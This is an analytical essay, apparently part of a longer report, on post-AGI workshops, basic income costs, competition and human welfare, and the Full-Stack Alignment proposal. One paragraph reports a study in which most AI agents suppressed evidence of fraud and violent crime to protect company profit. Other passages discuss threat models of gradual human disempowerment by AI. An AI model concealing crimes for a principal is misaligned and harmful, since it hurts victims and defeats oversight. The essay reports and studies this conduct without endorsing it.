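Yelizarova's announced subject was what a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work) would entail. Douglas took from her that a proper global one is enormously expensive, but he gave no figures.

Paying eight billion people $10 a day would cost $80 billion a day, or about $29 trillion a year. That is roughly a quarter of the world's annual output, which is about $120 trillion at market exchange rates. The payment would end extreme poverty, but it would not cover rent in most rich countries. The United States government's 2025 poverty guideline for a person living alone was $15,650 a year, about $43 a day. Paying everyone that much would cost about $125 trillion a year, slightly more than the world produces.

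These are gross costs. Governments could tax the money back from people who did not need it, which would reduce the cost substantially today but much less in an economy where few people earned wages. These figures also don't cover where the money would come from. Most large AI companies are in the United States or China, so a global payment would require a few governments to tax their own firms and send much of the proceeds abroad indefinitely.

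One commenter told Douglas this was wrong because after superintelligence there would be so much wealth that even 1 per cent of the AI companies would give everyone on Earth a far better life than now. Growth could indeed make $29 trillion a small share of world output. It would be 1 per cent if the economy were about 24 times its present size, which would take more than a century at 3 per cent annual growth, about seventeen years at 20 per cent and about eight at 50 per cent. Korinek had mentioned the last two rates as figures that people quote, and said he had no idea which was right.

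Douglas replied that he meant the period before then. A global income would need huge taxes, huge growth or both, and the transition would be fragile either way. If governments set the scheme up early, it has to survive that transition, but if they wait, the people who need it will have little leverage to demand it. The commenter may well be right about a rich enough future, but that does not address the loss of leverage, which the preprint had also raised.

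### Did perspectives converge?

Douglas was more hopeful after San Diego than Duvenaud had been after Vancouver. He thought nobody had a good answer to how the world could be nice for people after AGI, but that participants were beginning to converge on useful perspectives and approaches. He named only a few, including Korinek's advice to talk about relative prices. He also noticed that people seemed to become less pessimistic when they saw others working hard on the problem and more pessimistic when they thought about it themselves, which suggests that a workshop can raise morale without making progress on the question.

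An attendee replied that there had been fairly little specific, technical discussion of the economics and politics of life after AGI. He thought this was mostly because it is nobody's job to think about such questions, and only partly because they are difficult. He was not sure what he would change. Korinek's talk is a partial exception, but it fits this explanation because Korinek is paid to study the economics of AI.

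Douglas's impression of convergence should be treated with some caution. All four organisers in Vancouver had co-written the preprint, and its other two authors, Turan and David Krueger, were on the announced programmes in San Diego and Berkeley. Douglas observed that the topic is obscure enough to attract mainly people who already care about it. He found them a surprisingly diverse group, but agreement among people who chose to come is weak evidence that other economists or political scientists would agree.

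### Berkeley, May 2026

The third workshop returned to the original name. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* called for applications to a meeting on 23 and 24 May 2026 at Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. The call addressed machine learning, economics, political science and sociology. A month earlier, the ICLR machine-learning conference in Rio de Janeiro had hosted P-AGI's *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop*, which had different organisers and aimed to work out which research would stay relevant once AGI is widely available.

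Political economy was now the first theme, and the organisers asked how political systems could adapt "to a world where humans are no longer necessary". The other two themes focused more on AI systems than before. In Vancouver the organisers had asked about the roles people could play, but in Berkeley they asked what roles AIs might take on, how AIs would think about themselves, and what it would mean for them to act independently in the economy. Under cultural and moral change, they asked where AIs would get their values and whether notions of goodness converge, including for digital beings. The shift fits what Duvenaud had been posting on LessWrong, including several pieces on how AI models understand their own identity.

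The organisers had announced ten speakers. Paul Christiano was to describe "A typical, reasonably-good future". Samuel Hammond was to speak on statecraft after AGI, Sean Lavelle on military instability, and Michael Muthukrishna, who studies cultural evolution, on how it relates to alignment. Andrew Critch's title was "Schelling Goodness", David Dalrymple's "The Flourishing Coalition" and Anton Leicht's "The Permanent Periphery". Seb Krier was to speak on bargaining at scale and Krueger on the mechanics of pausing AGI, a topic that would not have fit the San Diego workshop, which assumed that people can control AI. Cotra was listed as tentative, with no topic.

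This list shows only what the organisers wanted people to discuss. Duvenaud's list of LessWrong posts includes no account of the event, and its latest item is the announcement. The central question had changed very little. In July 2025 the organisers asked whether harsh competition makes it hard to preserve uncompetitive values, and for May 2026 they asked whether any equilibria preserve "non-competitive human values".

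## Whether competition leaves room for human welfare

Speakers at the workshops kept returning to the theoretical question of whether a society that spends resources on people's welfare can last among rivals that spend nothing on it. If it can't, sharing out the wealth from AI only postpones the loss of that welfare. If it can, researchers need to find the conditions that protect such a society, some of which governments might be able to influence.

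### Carlsmith's locusts

Joe Carlsmith gave the fullest account of the problem. In its simplest form, he argued in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, power wins competitions, and power is different from goodness, by which he meant things like consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak. Anyone who gives up some goodness for more power therefore becomes more likely to win, and people who refuse to do this lose influence over time. He compared the process to an intense job that allows no holidays. If unconscious workers are cheaper, competition removes consciousness in the same way.

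Carlsmith thought this version was too vague to assess, so he separated several problems that people tend to run together.

Carlsmith thought that biological people would be hopelessly uncompetitive at almost all work once technology had matured. He pointed out that people who expect customers always to want human priests and poets are assuming that those customers will be people who still have money. A good future that depends on human work mattering in the long term would require massive restrictions on competition, and he doubted that this was the right path.

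But human values might compete even if human workers can't. Carlsmith gave the example of a parent who hires a security guard to protect the children. The guard does the work, but the parent's values direct it. After AGI, an AI system could take the guard's place, earning money and fighting wars for its owner, who would spend the proceeds on whatever he cared about. Carlsmith called this picture weird and flawed in many ways, but used it to ask whether a problem would remain even if the arrangement worked.

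He thought one would, because there are two kinds of "alignment tax", the competitive disadvantage of having AI serve good ends. One comes from the difficulty of pointing an AI system at any chosen goal, which might make development slower and more expensive. The other comes from the content of the goal. An AI system that perfectly follows an owner who refuses to lie will lose some contests to one whose owner is willing to lie. Technical alignment research could eliminate the first tax without reducing the second. Carlsmith considered this the cleanest way to explain why papers such as "Gradual Disempowerment" worry people even when they assume that alignment is solved. The explanation is clean partly because it reduces the worry to competition, a reduction Douglas had warned against.

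Carlsmith then distinguished competition that hurts everyone from competition that favours bad values. In an arms race, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals and could agree to have them. Space colonisation could be similar, with each party wasting resources to arrive first when all would rather go slowly. He was fairly optimistic about these cases, because nobody wants the waste and better technology might make promises easier to enforce.

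The harder case is one in which the strategy-stealing assumption fails. The assumption holds when a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, competes with an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. The utilitarian can copy everything the AI does to gather resources and then use them differently, so the two compete on equal terms. Carlsmith's counterexample was an agent he called a locust, which only wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust that reaches a new galaxy might burn nearly all of it to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Neither the utilitarian nor the paperclip maximiser would do this, because both want to use the galaxy. Nor can anyone negotiate a slower race with the locust, because it likes the race.

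Locusts are an extreme case, and Carlsmith listed other reasons why copying a rival might not work:

- Good agents may refuse to lie, cheat or steal.
- The most competitive strategy may involve suffering or tyranny, which only some competitors mind.
- Good agents may have to protect frail biological people, which gives their enemies an easy target.
- An agent that doesn't care whether its successors share its values saves the cost of making sure that they do.
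- Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others.
- An agent that stops to reflect can lose to one that doesn't, even if the hasty agent is making a mistake by its own standards.

Some people take comfort from the success of liberal democracies, but Carlsmith thought a hundred years of data was too little to show which political systems compete best.

An audience member objected that these asymmetries could also favour good agents, because bad ones have scruples and vulnerabilities too. Carlsmith conceded that his argument was a little unfair, since he could pick, from all possible values, the ones that beat his own. The competitors that actually arise may never have those values, which he considered a reason for hope. But the problem can appear without anyone designing a locust. For example, a charity that raises money to cure a disease may come to judge itself by how much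 it raises. If groups that value growth for its own sake tend to grow faster, selection will favour that change.

### What a one-point difference in growth does

Even a little spending on welfare can put a group at a disadvantage if it slows growth. Suppose two groups start with equal resources. One reinvests everything and grows at 10 per cent a year, while the other spends a little on its members' welfare and grows at 9 per cent. After *t* years, the slower group has (1.09/1.10)^*t* times as much as the faster one. After 100 years this ratio is about 0.40, so the slower group holds 29 per cent of the total. After 500 years it holds 1 per cent.

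After a century, the slower group still has about 5,500 times its starting wealth, so its members could live extremely well. Their welfare is threatened if the faster group can use its lead to outbid them for land and energy or beat them in a war. Otherwise, they lose influence over the world's direction but keep control of their own lives.

The calculation also depends on the gap lasting. Many of the costs of looking after people stay roughly the same however large the economy grows, because a population needs only so much food, housing and medicine. Paying everyone in the world $10 a day would take a smaller share of output as the economy grew. If the one-point gap halved every 20 years, the slower group would never fall below about 43 per cent of the total. The gap lasts if the slower group wants its welfare spending to rise in step with its wealth, or if the price of land and energy rises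 as fast as output.

Copying would also close the gap in growth rates. If the slower group adopted its rival's methods after 50 years, its share would stop falling at about 39 per cent. This is an example of the strategy-stealing assumption, which favours groups that can postpone consumption. A utilitarian could reinvest everything for a thousand years and be generous afterwards, but living people need to consume in the meantime.

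Compounding also has limits. Once groups are expanding through space near a maximum speed, their territory grows with the cube of the distance they have travelled, so a small advantage in speed no longer compounds. If two groups expand in separate directions and one is 1 per cent slower, its share settles at about 49 per cent, as long as the faster group doesn't circle round and cut it off. Carlsmith's locust, which burned a galaxy to go 1 per cent faster, would therefore have gained little territory in return.

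Defence might matter most. One commenter on the transcript put the chance that defence is easier than attack in space at about 80 per cent, because everything is far away and whoever reaches a resource first can easily protect it. He therefore thought that ignoring locusts would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value. Another commenter answered that the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets, which would make defence difficult. These figures are guesses, and Carlsmith was wary of anyone confident about how space warfare would go. The same reasoning applies on Earth. North Korea's economy has grown far more slowly than South Korea's for decades, but the regime survives because attacking it would bring heavy losses. Strong defence protects slow growers of every kind, including states that treat their citizens badly.

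### The price of limiting competition

If copying fails and defence is weak, one classic answer, Carlsmith wrote, is to restrict the competition. Governments could forbid people to create agents with locust-like values, or limit reproduction, military power, space colonisation or technical progress. He found this frightening and compared it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Whoever enforces the limits needs great foresight and control. People who call for such control usually imagine a good version of it, but they might get totalitarianism or a world that stops learning.

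It also might not work. Selection operates on firms, ideas and factions as well as on states, and Carlsmith wondered whether an authority would have to shut down all of it. An audience member added that a civilisation that limited its own growth might one day meet aliens that had not. Carlsmith agreed that it would then lose or end up in an arms race, but guessed that life is too rare for them ever to meet.

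Before accepting the risks of restraint, people should know how bad unlimited competition would be, and Carlsmith thought the usual picture might be too bleak. Locusts would need intelligence to build spaceships and solve new problems. If consciousness comes with any mind that can model itself and the world, a locust world would contain a lot of it. Such a world might also be diverse, because new strategies would keep appearing. He was less hopeful about pleasure, and he didn't expect much beauty, giving missiles as an example of something highly optimised but not very beautiful. He concluded that unlimited competition was plausibly bad enough that nobody should simply allow it, and that the best futures would need a good deal of restraint despite the risks. An audience member remarked that this sounded like what liberal democracies already do with capitalism, and he accepted that the true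 answer might be slightly boring.

### Rivalry between states

Morgan MacInnes brought the question closer to the present by considering competition among states rather than locusts. His talk in Vancouver presented joint work with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Google DeepMind. The closest published version is "Anarchy as Architect" (2024), by MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe, in International Studies Quarterly. In the title, "anarchy" means the absence of any authority above states.

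According to Schaeffer's notes, MacInnes separated three ways in which AI could lead to a bad future: bad technology, bad actors and bad evolution. He focused on evolution. He argued that a society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes with other societies, so competition selects among institutions over time. Under enough pressure, an apparently harmless technology can then reduce welfare by giving an advantage to institutions that limit it.

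The two premises are hard to deny, but they don't settle how often the conclusion applies. Competition harms people only when the institutions that win are also worse to live under. MacInnes drew parallels with past episodes, including the spread of farming. Judging by their skeletons, people in many early farming communities were shorter and sicker than the foragers before them. But farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers could outnumber foragers and take over their territory without anyone having to choose worse health.

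The economists Levine and Modica analyse such competition in *Conflict and the Evolution of Societies*. In their model, societies expand through conflict, which in the long run favours institutions that maximise free resources. Free resources are the output left after subsistence, incentives to work, and other claims such as transfer payments and the elite's share.

Suppose that one country produces 100 and spends 70 on its people, which leaves 30 for its army. Its neighbour produces 80 and spends 40 on its people, which leaves 40. The neighbour is poorer and its people consume less, but it can afford the larger army. Today it can cut spending on its people only so far, because hungry and uneducated workers produce less. If machines produced everything, spending on people would no longer add to output, and the country with the most free resources would be the one that spent nothing on them.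 This last step is an inference from the model, which concerns societies that live on human work, but it makes the preprint's argument about the state more precise.

Defeating all rivals might not improve welfare. In *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, the same two economists found that when outsiders have little influence, conflict tends to leave one dominant power. In their simple example, that power sets inefficiently high taxes and pays its officials highly, and welfare is low.

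*War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems*, however, questions the familiar idea that wars drive states to extract more from their people. In its account, leaders take as much as they can at any level of foreign competition, because they always face rivals at home. If so, a treaty that ended military rivalry wouldn't make governments any kinder. This fits Douglas's suspicion that officials in a world government would still compete with one another.

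Rivalry has also improved welfare at times. During the Boer War, the British army rejected many volunteers as physically unfit, and the resulting alarm helped bring in free school meals in 1906. A government that needed healthy soldiers had a military reason to feed poor children. An army of machines would remove that reason, so this history is less reassuring about a rivalry fought with AI.

### When two states can both keep welfare

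Liam Patell, replying to MacInnes, argued that the erosion isn't inevitable, using evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful strategies spread and unsuccessful ones die out. The theory began in biology, but the evolution can also be cultural, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) explains. For instance, a government may copy a successful neighbour. Patell argued that when only two states compete, there is an equilibrium that maintains welfare. The Schwartz Reisman Institute described the two-state case as an example of the conditions his result requires.

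This illustration is much simpler than a real model, and its numbers are invented. Each of two states either keeps its welfare spending or cuts it to pay for weapons and machines. Each state's payoff combines its prosperity and security.

| This state | The rival | Payoff when cutting pays well | Payoff when cutting pays badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps | Keeps | 3 | 3 |
| Cuts | Keeps | 4 | 2.5 |
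| Keeps | Cuts | 1 | 1 |
| Cuts | Cuts | 2 | 2 |

When the gain from cutting is large, a state does better by cutting whether its rival cuts (2 rather than 1) or not (4 rather than 3). Both states therefore cut and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if neither cut. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the situation MacInnes feared.

Lowering the payoff for being the only state to cut welfare spending from 4 to 2.5 changes the result. If the rival keeps its spending, a state now gets 3 by keeping its own and 2.5 by cutting it, so neither has a reason to cut first. If the rival cuts, it is still better to cut. The two stable outcomes are that both keep or both cut, and a state's choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. If it thinks the rival will keep welfare with probability *p*, keeping gives it an average of 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, and cutting gives 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*),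 or 2 + 0.5*p*. Keeping is better when *p* is above two thirds.

The outcome depends heavily on the payoff to a state that cuts welfare while its rival keeps it. That payoff will be low if cuts cause unrest, drive skilled people abroad or make workers less productive. AI could weaken all of these effects and so raise the payoff. At a payoff of 2.9, each state needs to be more than 90 per cent confident that the other will keep welfare to do the same, and at 3 or above the outcome in which both keep it is no longer stable. Governments could lower the payoff. For example, a trading bloc could charge tariffs on any country that neglected its people, as long as members could agree on what counts as neglect.

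The number of states matters too. Suppose one rival cutting welfare is enough to threaten everyone else, and each rival decides independently. With two states, each will keep welfare only if it thinks the other is more than 67 per cent likely to do the same. With three states, the threshold for each rival is 82 per cent, and with ten it is about 96 per cent. Welfare would therefore be harder to maintain if many countries had advanced AI than if only two did, even if every country preferred the good outcome.

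States also interact repeatedly, which helps protect welfare. Under the harsher payoffs, in which cutting yields 4, each state might keep its welfare spending until the other cuts, and then cut permanently. A state that cuts first would then gain 1 that year and lose 1 in every later year. If it values next year at least half as much as this one, it gains nothing overall by cutting. But the threat works only if the other state notices the cut and can still respond. A state that expected a few months' lead in AI to give it permanent superiority would not expect those later losses, so the threat would not deter it.

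*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) offers a version of this question that researchers can test on language models. It adapts the board game Diplomacy, in which players fight over territories called supply centres. Players score points for supply centres that aren't supporting a military unit, so a player with three centres and three units scores nothing. A mathematical appendix analyses a peaceful outcome in which every player earns two points a year, the highest possible total. It then considers what happens if one player arms and seizes more territory. In one case, the rival can take back enough to leave the attacker no better off. The proof can be checked, but it applies to a board game whose rules fix how easily a rival can retaliate.

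### Would the winners be kind?

Beren Millidge's San Diego talk was more hopeful than Carlsmith's about the values that competition among AIs would produce. Competition could favour cooperative values because agents in a repeated game do better if others can trust them. An agent that values honesty for its own sake may be easier to trust than one that recalculates each time whether to cheat. People probably acquired some of their moral feelings this way. The argument is strongest when there are many AIs of similar strength, none can destroy the others, and all can see who has broken a promise.

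Carlsmith had considered the idea in July and was only partly persuaded, because "People aren't nice to the weak". His objection is hard to answer, because cooperation of this kind extends to those who can return a favour or punish a betrayal. A group of AIs could be fair to one another and have no reason to be fair to people, much as firms honour contracts with their suppliers and still close the factory that a town depends on. If AIs had recognisable values, their society would be less alien, but people would also need those AIs to value them.

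Richard Ngo started from this inequality. His comparison with parents and children avoids the weakness in the argument from cooperation, since a parent doesn't feed a baby in order to trade with it. But his proposal still faces Carlsmith's second tax, because an AI that looks after people uses resources that a rival could spend on growth. If care takes a fixed amount of resources, the caring AI loses only a little ground. If people's needs rise with its wealth, or if its rivals can threaten to harm the people it protects, caring puts it at a lasting disadvantage. Ngo's proposal therefore needs both a kind AI and either strong defence or some limit on competition.

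Human societies don't rely on parental love alone to protect children. Courts can remove a child from a cruel home because they are more powerful than the parents. If the most capable AIs had all the power, no outside body could protect people in this way. People would have to depend on the AIs to watch one another, and on some of them caring enough to act.

### What the models leave out

All of these models treat a group or a state as a single player, but ministers, generals and company owners make the decisions, and their payoffs can differ from the country's. Suppose that cutting welfare gives the country a payoff of 2.5, which leaves it worse off, but gives the officials in charge a payoff of 4 because they control the money saved. The officials will then cut welfare, and the equilibrium that would have protected it won't exist. The preprint's central claim was that officials would need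 citizens less, so ignoring officials' separate interests matters more here than in an ordinary model of trade or war.

The models also assume that values are fixed. In the growth example, no one switches between the slower group and its rival, and no state changes its view of what welfare is. Carlsmith mentioned persuasion and value drift, but nobody included them in a calculation. A group can lose far more than one percentage point a year if its children adopt the other group's values, and AI systems that talk to everyone could speed this up in either direction.

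One listener suggested to Carlsmith that competition among AIs might give people what they want, since competitive markets reward firms for doing so. He replied that markets respond to people in proportion to their money. If AI agents owned most of the wealth, a thriving market would mostly serve them. The proposals on AI representatives bear on whether people could use their remaining wealth to strike better bargains.

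Competitive strength may not be a single quantity. Carlsmith noted that one strategy can beat a second, the second can beat a third and the third can beat the first, and that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land. The growth example assumes a single quantity, since the faster-growing group wins everywhere and always. If no strategy wins everywhere, a society that cared about welfare might survive indefinitely in some niche, and the question would become how large that niche is.

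None of the speakers estimated how much competitive strength a society with AGI would lose by looking after its people, which is the figure that matters most. Existing data can't provide it directly. Economists can compare welfare spending and growth across countries, but people do the work in all of those countries, so part of the spending on health and schools pays for itself. An estimate for an economy run by machines would have to exclude that return, and it would depend heavily on the future prices of land and energy.

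## The full-stack alignment proposal

The models of competition address whether a society can keep looking after its people, and assume that it knows what those people value. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) starts with whether it does know, and proposes aligning AI systems and the institutions around them, at the same time, with what people value. Edelman and colleagues agree with Kulveit and colleagues that intent alignment is not enough. They add that companies, markets and governments work with crude measures of what people care about, and that powerful AI will pursue those measures far more effectively.

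Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, tested how AI agents behave when loyalty to a company means harming others. The agents had to maximise the company's profit, and in most instances they chose to suppress evidence of fraud and violent crime to protect it. A minority of the 16 models did not do this, so developers could presumably train the rest to refuse without changing companies. Full-stack alignment is more useful where nobody commits a crime and every system works as designed.

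### From a public plan to a preprint

The Full Stack Alignment Task Force maintains an undated public plan that appears to be an early draft of the proposal. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a small nonprofit where Edelman, Lowe and Klingefjord work, coordinates the task force, which consists of researchers and policymakers at many institutions.

The task force blames what it calls the Standard Institution Design Toolkit, which includes microeconomics, game theory and social choice theory (the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision). These theories treat a person as a fixed set of preferences. The task force objects that other people cannot inspect these preferences, which refer to no underlying idea of what is good and ignore shared norms and group identity. Under the plan's strategy, research would lead to agreement among experts, then to policies and a few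 flagship projects, and finally to wide adoption. The task force hopes this will realign democracies, markets and even geopolitics.

By ICML 2025, Lowe, Edelman and colleagues had added a second target in *Full-Stack Alignment*. Their poster for a workshop on human feedback also criticised writing values down as plain text, for example in a prompt. Between the poster and the December preprint, the author list grew from 22 to 32, with Duvenaud among the additions, and the central claim became more cautious and easier to defend. According to the poster's abstract, perfectly intent-aligned AI "will lead to dangerous outcomes" inside misaligned institutions, but in the preprint's abstract it "can lead to bad outcomes". The preprint has little on how to get the ideas adopted, so the plan remains the fuller document on that subject.

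### How a wish for connection becomes revenue

Suppose a woman opens a social media app because she wants to feel closer to her friends. Nobody can measure closeness directly, but the app records clicks and minutes, so its developers train the recommender system to increase engagement. The company tracks daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Even if everyone in this chain is honest, the revenue figure is the same whether she spent the evening getting back in touch with a friend or scrolling compulsively.

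The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment*, which announced the programme, says regulators are also poorly informed because they end up with takedown requests and compliance reports. It describes similar losses elsewhere, as when a child's love of learning becomes a test score or a patient's wish for good health becomes a list of billable procedures. Edelman and colleagues call the layers a "stack", though they note that real institutions do not form a strict hierarchy.

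They give three reasons why this keeps happening. First, incentives at one level distort values at another, as with the app. Second, people struggle to discover or express collective goals. Political pressure makes schools concentrate on test scores, so parents and voters compare schools by their scores, and policy debates are about how to raise them. A town might prefer schools that produce creative or well-rounded citizens, but nobody offers it that choice. Third, societies renegotiate their arrangements too slowly. Elections and regulation take years or decades, while technology changes much faster. These problems can reinforce one another, since a regulator who receives only takedown counts may need years to notice a harm that those counts don't capture.

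### The case against preferences

Preferentist models of value represent what people care about only as rankings of outcomes or as utility functions, which assign each outcome a number. Kidney exchanges and school admissions systems rely on these models, as does a standard way of training chatbots, in which people choose the better of two answers and developers train the chatbot towards those choices.

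Edelman and colleagues mainly object that a preference ranking mixes values with everything else that affects a choice. Someone may put career before family out of ambition or because of pressure, and the ranking is the same in both cases. An economist who infers preferences from behaviour would record compulsive scrolling as a preference for scrolling.

Rankings also leave out reasons. Suppose one group defends free speech because it helps people find the truth, and another wants limits because some speech threatens people's dignity. Each can answer the other's argument, and they may find a position both accept. A preference model records only that they rank two options in opposite orders, so their moral disagreement looks like a difference in taste. Similarly, the rejection of slavery looks like an arbitrary change in preferences rather than progress.

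Finally, preference models treat shared practices as private benefits. An audience claps because clapping is how people there show appreciation, but a preference model has to assume that each person gets some reward from it. Many voters ask what would happen if everyone stayed at home, rather than calculating the effect of their own vote, and a model of individual preferences cannot easily represent that reasoning.

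These complaints matter little in a case like kidney exchange, where nearly every patient wants a compatible kidney and a ranking of their preferences leaves out almost nothing. They matter most when people's wants are confused, shared with others or still forming.

Economists also have richer preference models. Some exclude choices made under conditions such as addiction, and others correct for biases or ask people what they would like to prefer. Edelman and colleagues answer that each of these depends on a judgement from outside the model, such as which conditions make a choice unreliable. They add that such methods filter out bad data but do not supply the missing reasons or shared norms. Surveys have a similar problem. There are infinitely many possible comparisons, so a researcher who wants to know whether someone values integrity must already understand integrity well enough to ask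 about keeping promises under pressure.

This is a good argument that a preference model needs a theory of value, but it doesn't show that researchers must abandon preferences. Edelman and colleagues accept that rankings could encode reasons if the set of possible outcomes were impractically large, and that some existing work combines the two approaches. An economist could agree with every criticism and call the result a better preference model. The remaining question is practical: which representation is easier to build and check? Answering it would require working versions of both.

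### The case against plain text

Values-as-text means stating values in free text, such as a constitution or prompt, with no account of what a value is. Suppose a developer instructs an AI system to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers helps the student pass, refusing helps the student learn, and explaining the concepts does some of both. The instruction doesn't specify how helpfulness relates to learning or honesty, so the system's response depends on patterns in its training data and may differ the next time.

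Edelman and colleagues compare guiding an AI system with written principles such as "be helpful" and "be safe" to programming in a language without a type system, the set of rules that stops a programmer from doing things like adding a number to a name. If the system does something harmful, its developers can't easily tell whether it misread "helpful", misread "safe" or combined them badly. Knowing how it behaves with two principles does not tell them how it will behave with three. If they add "but be safe" after an accident, it may start refusing all medical questions. The system can ask the user to clarify, but it still has no criterion for recognising a good answer.

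Free text can also include things that are not values. When researchers ask the public what an AI system should value, some people reply with slogans such as "Abolish the Police" or "Family Values". A slogan may stand for a considered position on community safety or child welfare, or it may only show which side someone is on. People also accept a chatbot's suggestions, and a developer who later reads the conversation may mistake those suggestions for the user's own views.

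The criticism is strongest against short lists of principles. Edelman and colleagues exempt law because it has precedents, procedures for interpretation and defined roles. A constitution that ranked its principles, gave reasons for them and worked through hard cases would share some of those features. Their own alternative also relies on text. One consideration in their most fully discussed example is whether someone has opportunities to consult trusted mentors, a phrase that a person or a language model still has to interpret. They criticise text because nobody can prove that a system following it will never recommend self-harm, but they offer no such proof for their own approach.

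### What a replacement has to do

Edelman and colleagues want to replace both approaches with thick models of value. These are structured representations that separate values from passing wants and record how values relate to reasons, norms and situations. The models would have to meet three requirements, which roughly match the three causes of failure:

- They should resist distortion. A good model would separate love or responsibility from fads and addictions. It would also separate a change of mind that someone would endorse on reflection from one that manipulation has produced.
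- They should represent shared values and norms, including public goods such as trust within a community, so that people can see and pursue goals they hold in common.
- They should carry over to new situations. If a model records why people agreed to a rule, a regulator can apply the reason to a product that did not exist when they agreed to it.

To meet these requirements, researchers have to restrict what can count as a value. They might exclude things that are only a means to something else, such as acquiring wealth, or require evidence that a community really follows a norm. They might ask whether a value stays useful from many points of view, as honesty tends to. Or they might accept a new value only if it improves on an old one. For example, respect for the other person may improve on honesty and tact by explaining which should come first when they conflict. The most developed attempt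 so far is the moral graph, a map of values linked by people's judgements about which is wiser in a given situation.

Edelman and colleagues compare these restrictions to a grammar, which limits the form of a sentence but not its content. The comparison is too generous because the restrictions also limit content. For example, the model does not count wealth as a value, even for someone who thinks it is worth having for its own sake. Whoever defines "improvement" also decides which changes of mind count as progress. Thick models may still be more open than a fixed moral theory, but they are not neutral, and a government or company that controlled the definitions would have considerable power over the results.

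### Would a better record change what firms do?

A faithful record of people's values doesn't by itself give a company any reason to act on it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an app's current ranking of posts keeps each user for 60 minutes a day, and that a ranking better for their friendships would keep them for 40. If advertisers pay one cent a minute, the company would lose 20 cents per user per day, or $73 a year, by switching, even if it had a perfect model of what its users want.

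Twitter had a real version of this problem. According to Hindustan Times' *World lacks rigorous scientific methods to test AI safety*, Rumman Chowdhury led a team there that found the platform was surfacing more right-wing content. Her working hypothesis was that the algorithm was promoting whatever people engaged with, as its designers intended. Nobody had the authority to decide what was fair, and the company dissolved the team after Elon Musk bought Twitter. The change of owner makes this an imperfect test, but the company had the information and no obligation to act on it.

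Edelman and colleagues suggest AI-enabled market intermediaries that would negotiate for large groups of consumers and pay suppliers according to how much they improved their customers' lives, judged by the customers' own values. A gym would earn money when its members stayed fit, instead of collecting fees from people who never come. In the app example, the intermediary would have to offer more than 20 cents per user per day, so it would need to persuade people to pay over $73 a year for something they now get free. Edelman and colleagues also suggest higher taxes on harmful activity, such as selling addictive products, and on activity detached from human welfare, such as zero-sum financial speculation.

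Under either scheme, money changes the company's behaviour and the thick model only measures the result. Companies would then start to target the measurement itself. A gym paid for its members' fitness could recruit people who were already fit, and a company might find it cheaper to influence the assessment than to improve anyone's life. Edelman and colleagues' open questions include how to resist manipulation and who should bear the risk when results take years to appear.

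The disempowerment argument raises a deeper difficulty. Edelman and colleagues count the loss of human agency after AGI among the failures they want to prevent, and trace it to economic measures that omit human flourishing and markets that put no price on what is meaningful. Kulveit and colleagues trace it to firms and states no longer needing people. If they are right, a government could measure its citizens' flourishing very well and still neglect them, and an intermediary would have influence only while its members had money to spend. A good record of what people value could still help them use whatever power they have, because voters can't easily demand better schools if they can't say what better means.

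Ordinary regulation can also change what firms pay for. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025) describes a shift from intent-based to outcome-based liability, under which a firm could be responsible for harm its AI system causes even if nobody intended it. Product liability already works this way for unreasonably dangerous goods. If a court made the app's owner pay more than 20 cents a day for each harmed user, the owner would have a reason to change the ranking even without a model of what those users valued.

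Edelman and colleagues reply that human regulators will be too slow, and that countries that rely on them may struggle to compete. They consider an AI regulator that uses people's past preferences to guess what they would approve, but object that it would lack accountability and would assume that preferences never change. They prefer AI representatives that work from a structured record of their constituents' values and use it to justify each decision. Their point about speed is convincing for rules that name particular products. It is weaker for liability, which applies to a new product from the day it is launched, even if the court case takes years. A more serious limit of liability is that courts compensate only recognised injuries, which don't include a friendship that never deepened. Thick models might be most useful for helping lawmakers define harms that the law now misses.

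In a table comparing the three approaches, Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "Still mostly theoretical" and say that few implementations exist. The table lists familiar failures of the older approaches, such as endless scrolling, but hypothetical successes for thick models, such as democratic AI agents that negotiate limits on infrastructure projects in real time. A fair comparison would require people to have used thick models long enough to see how they fail.

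### Which institution's reasoning?

*Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) offers a way to examine the decisions about whose judgements to collect, and how, that come before an AI system can reflect anyone's values. Atrisha Sarkar is also a core contributor to the full-stack preprint. An institutional logic is the set of assumptions, values and practices that makes some decisions seem reasonable within a type of institution. For example, expertise is a source of legitimacy in a profession, as share price is in a market and democratic participation is in a state.

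A company that needs people to compare chatbot answers could hire the cheapest crowdworkers, recruit doctors and teachers, or ask members of the communities the chatbot will affect. These choices would follow the logic of a market, a profession and a community, and each could produce a different chatbot. Published information about the model and its training data might not show why the company chose one over the others.

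The method has five parts. Analysts identify which logics are at work, examine how they relate to one another, trace how the AI system might disrupt other institutions, study how the organisation responds, and link the results to a catalogue of possible harms. For the first part, Sarkar and Faik give three techniques:

- Analysts can compare the company's decisions with the typical features of each institution.
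- They can count telling phrases in its documents, such as "return on investment" for a corporate logic or "fairness metrics" for a professional one.
- They can interview and observe the people involved, and let the categories emerge from what they find.

Counting phrases is the easiest of these methods for outsiders to repeat, but it measures how a company describes itself. A firm can publish pages about fairness and still pay its annotators by the item. Interviews could reveal the difference, but only if the company gives the researchers access. Sarkar and Faik illustrate the framework with an AI tutoring system. A stronger test would have two teams analyse the same company and check whether they identified the same logics.

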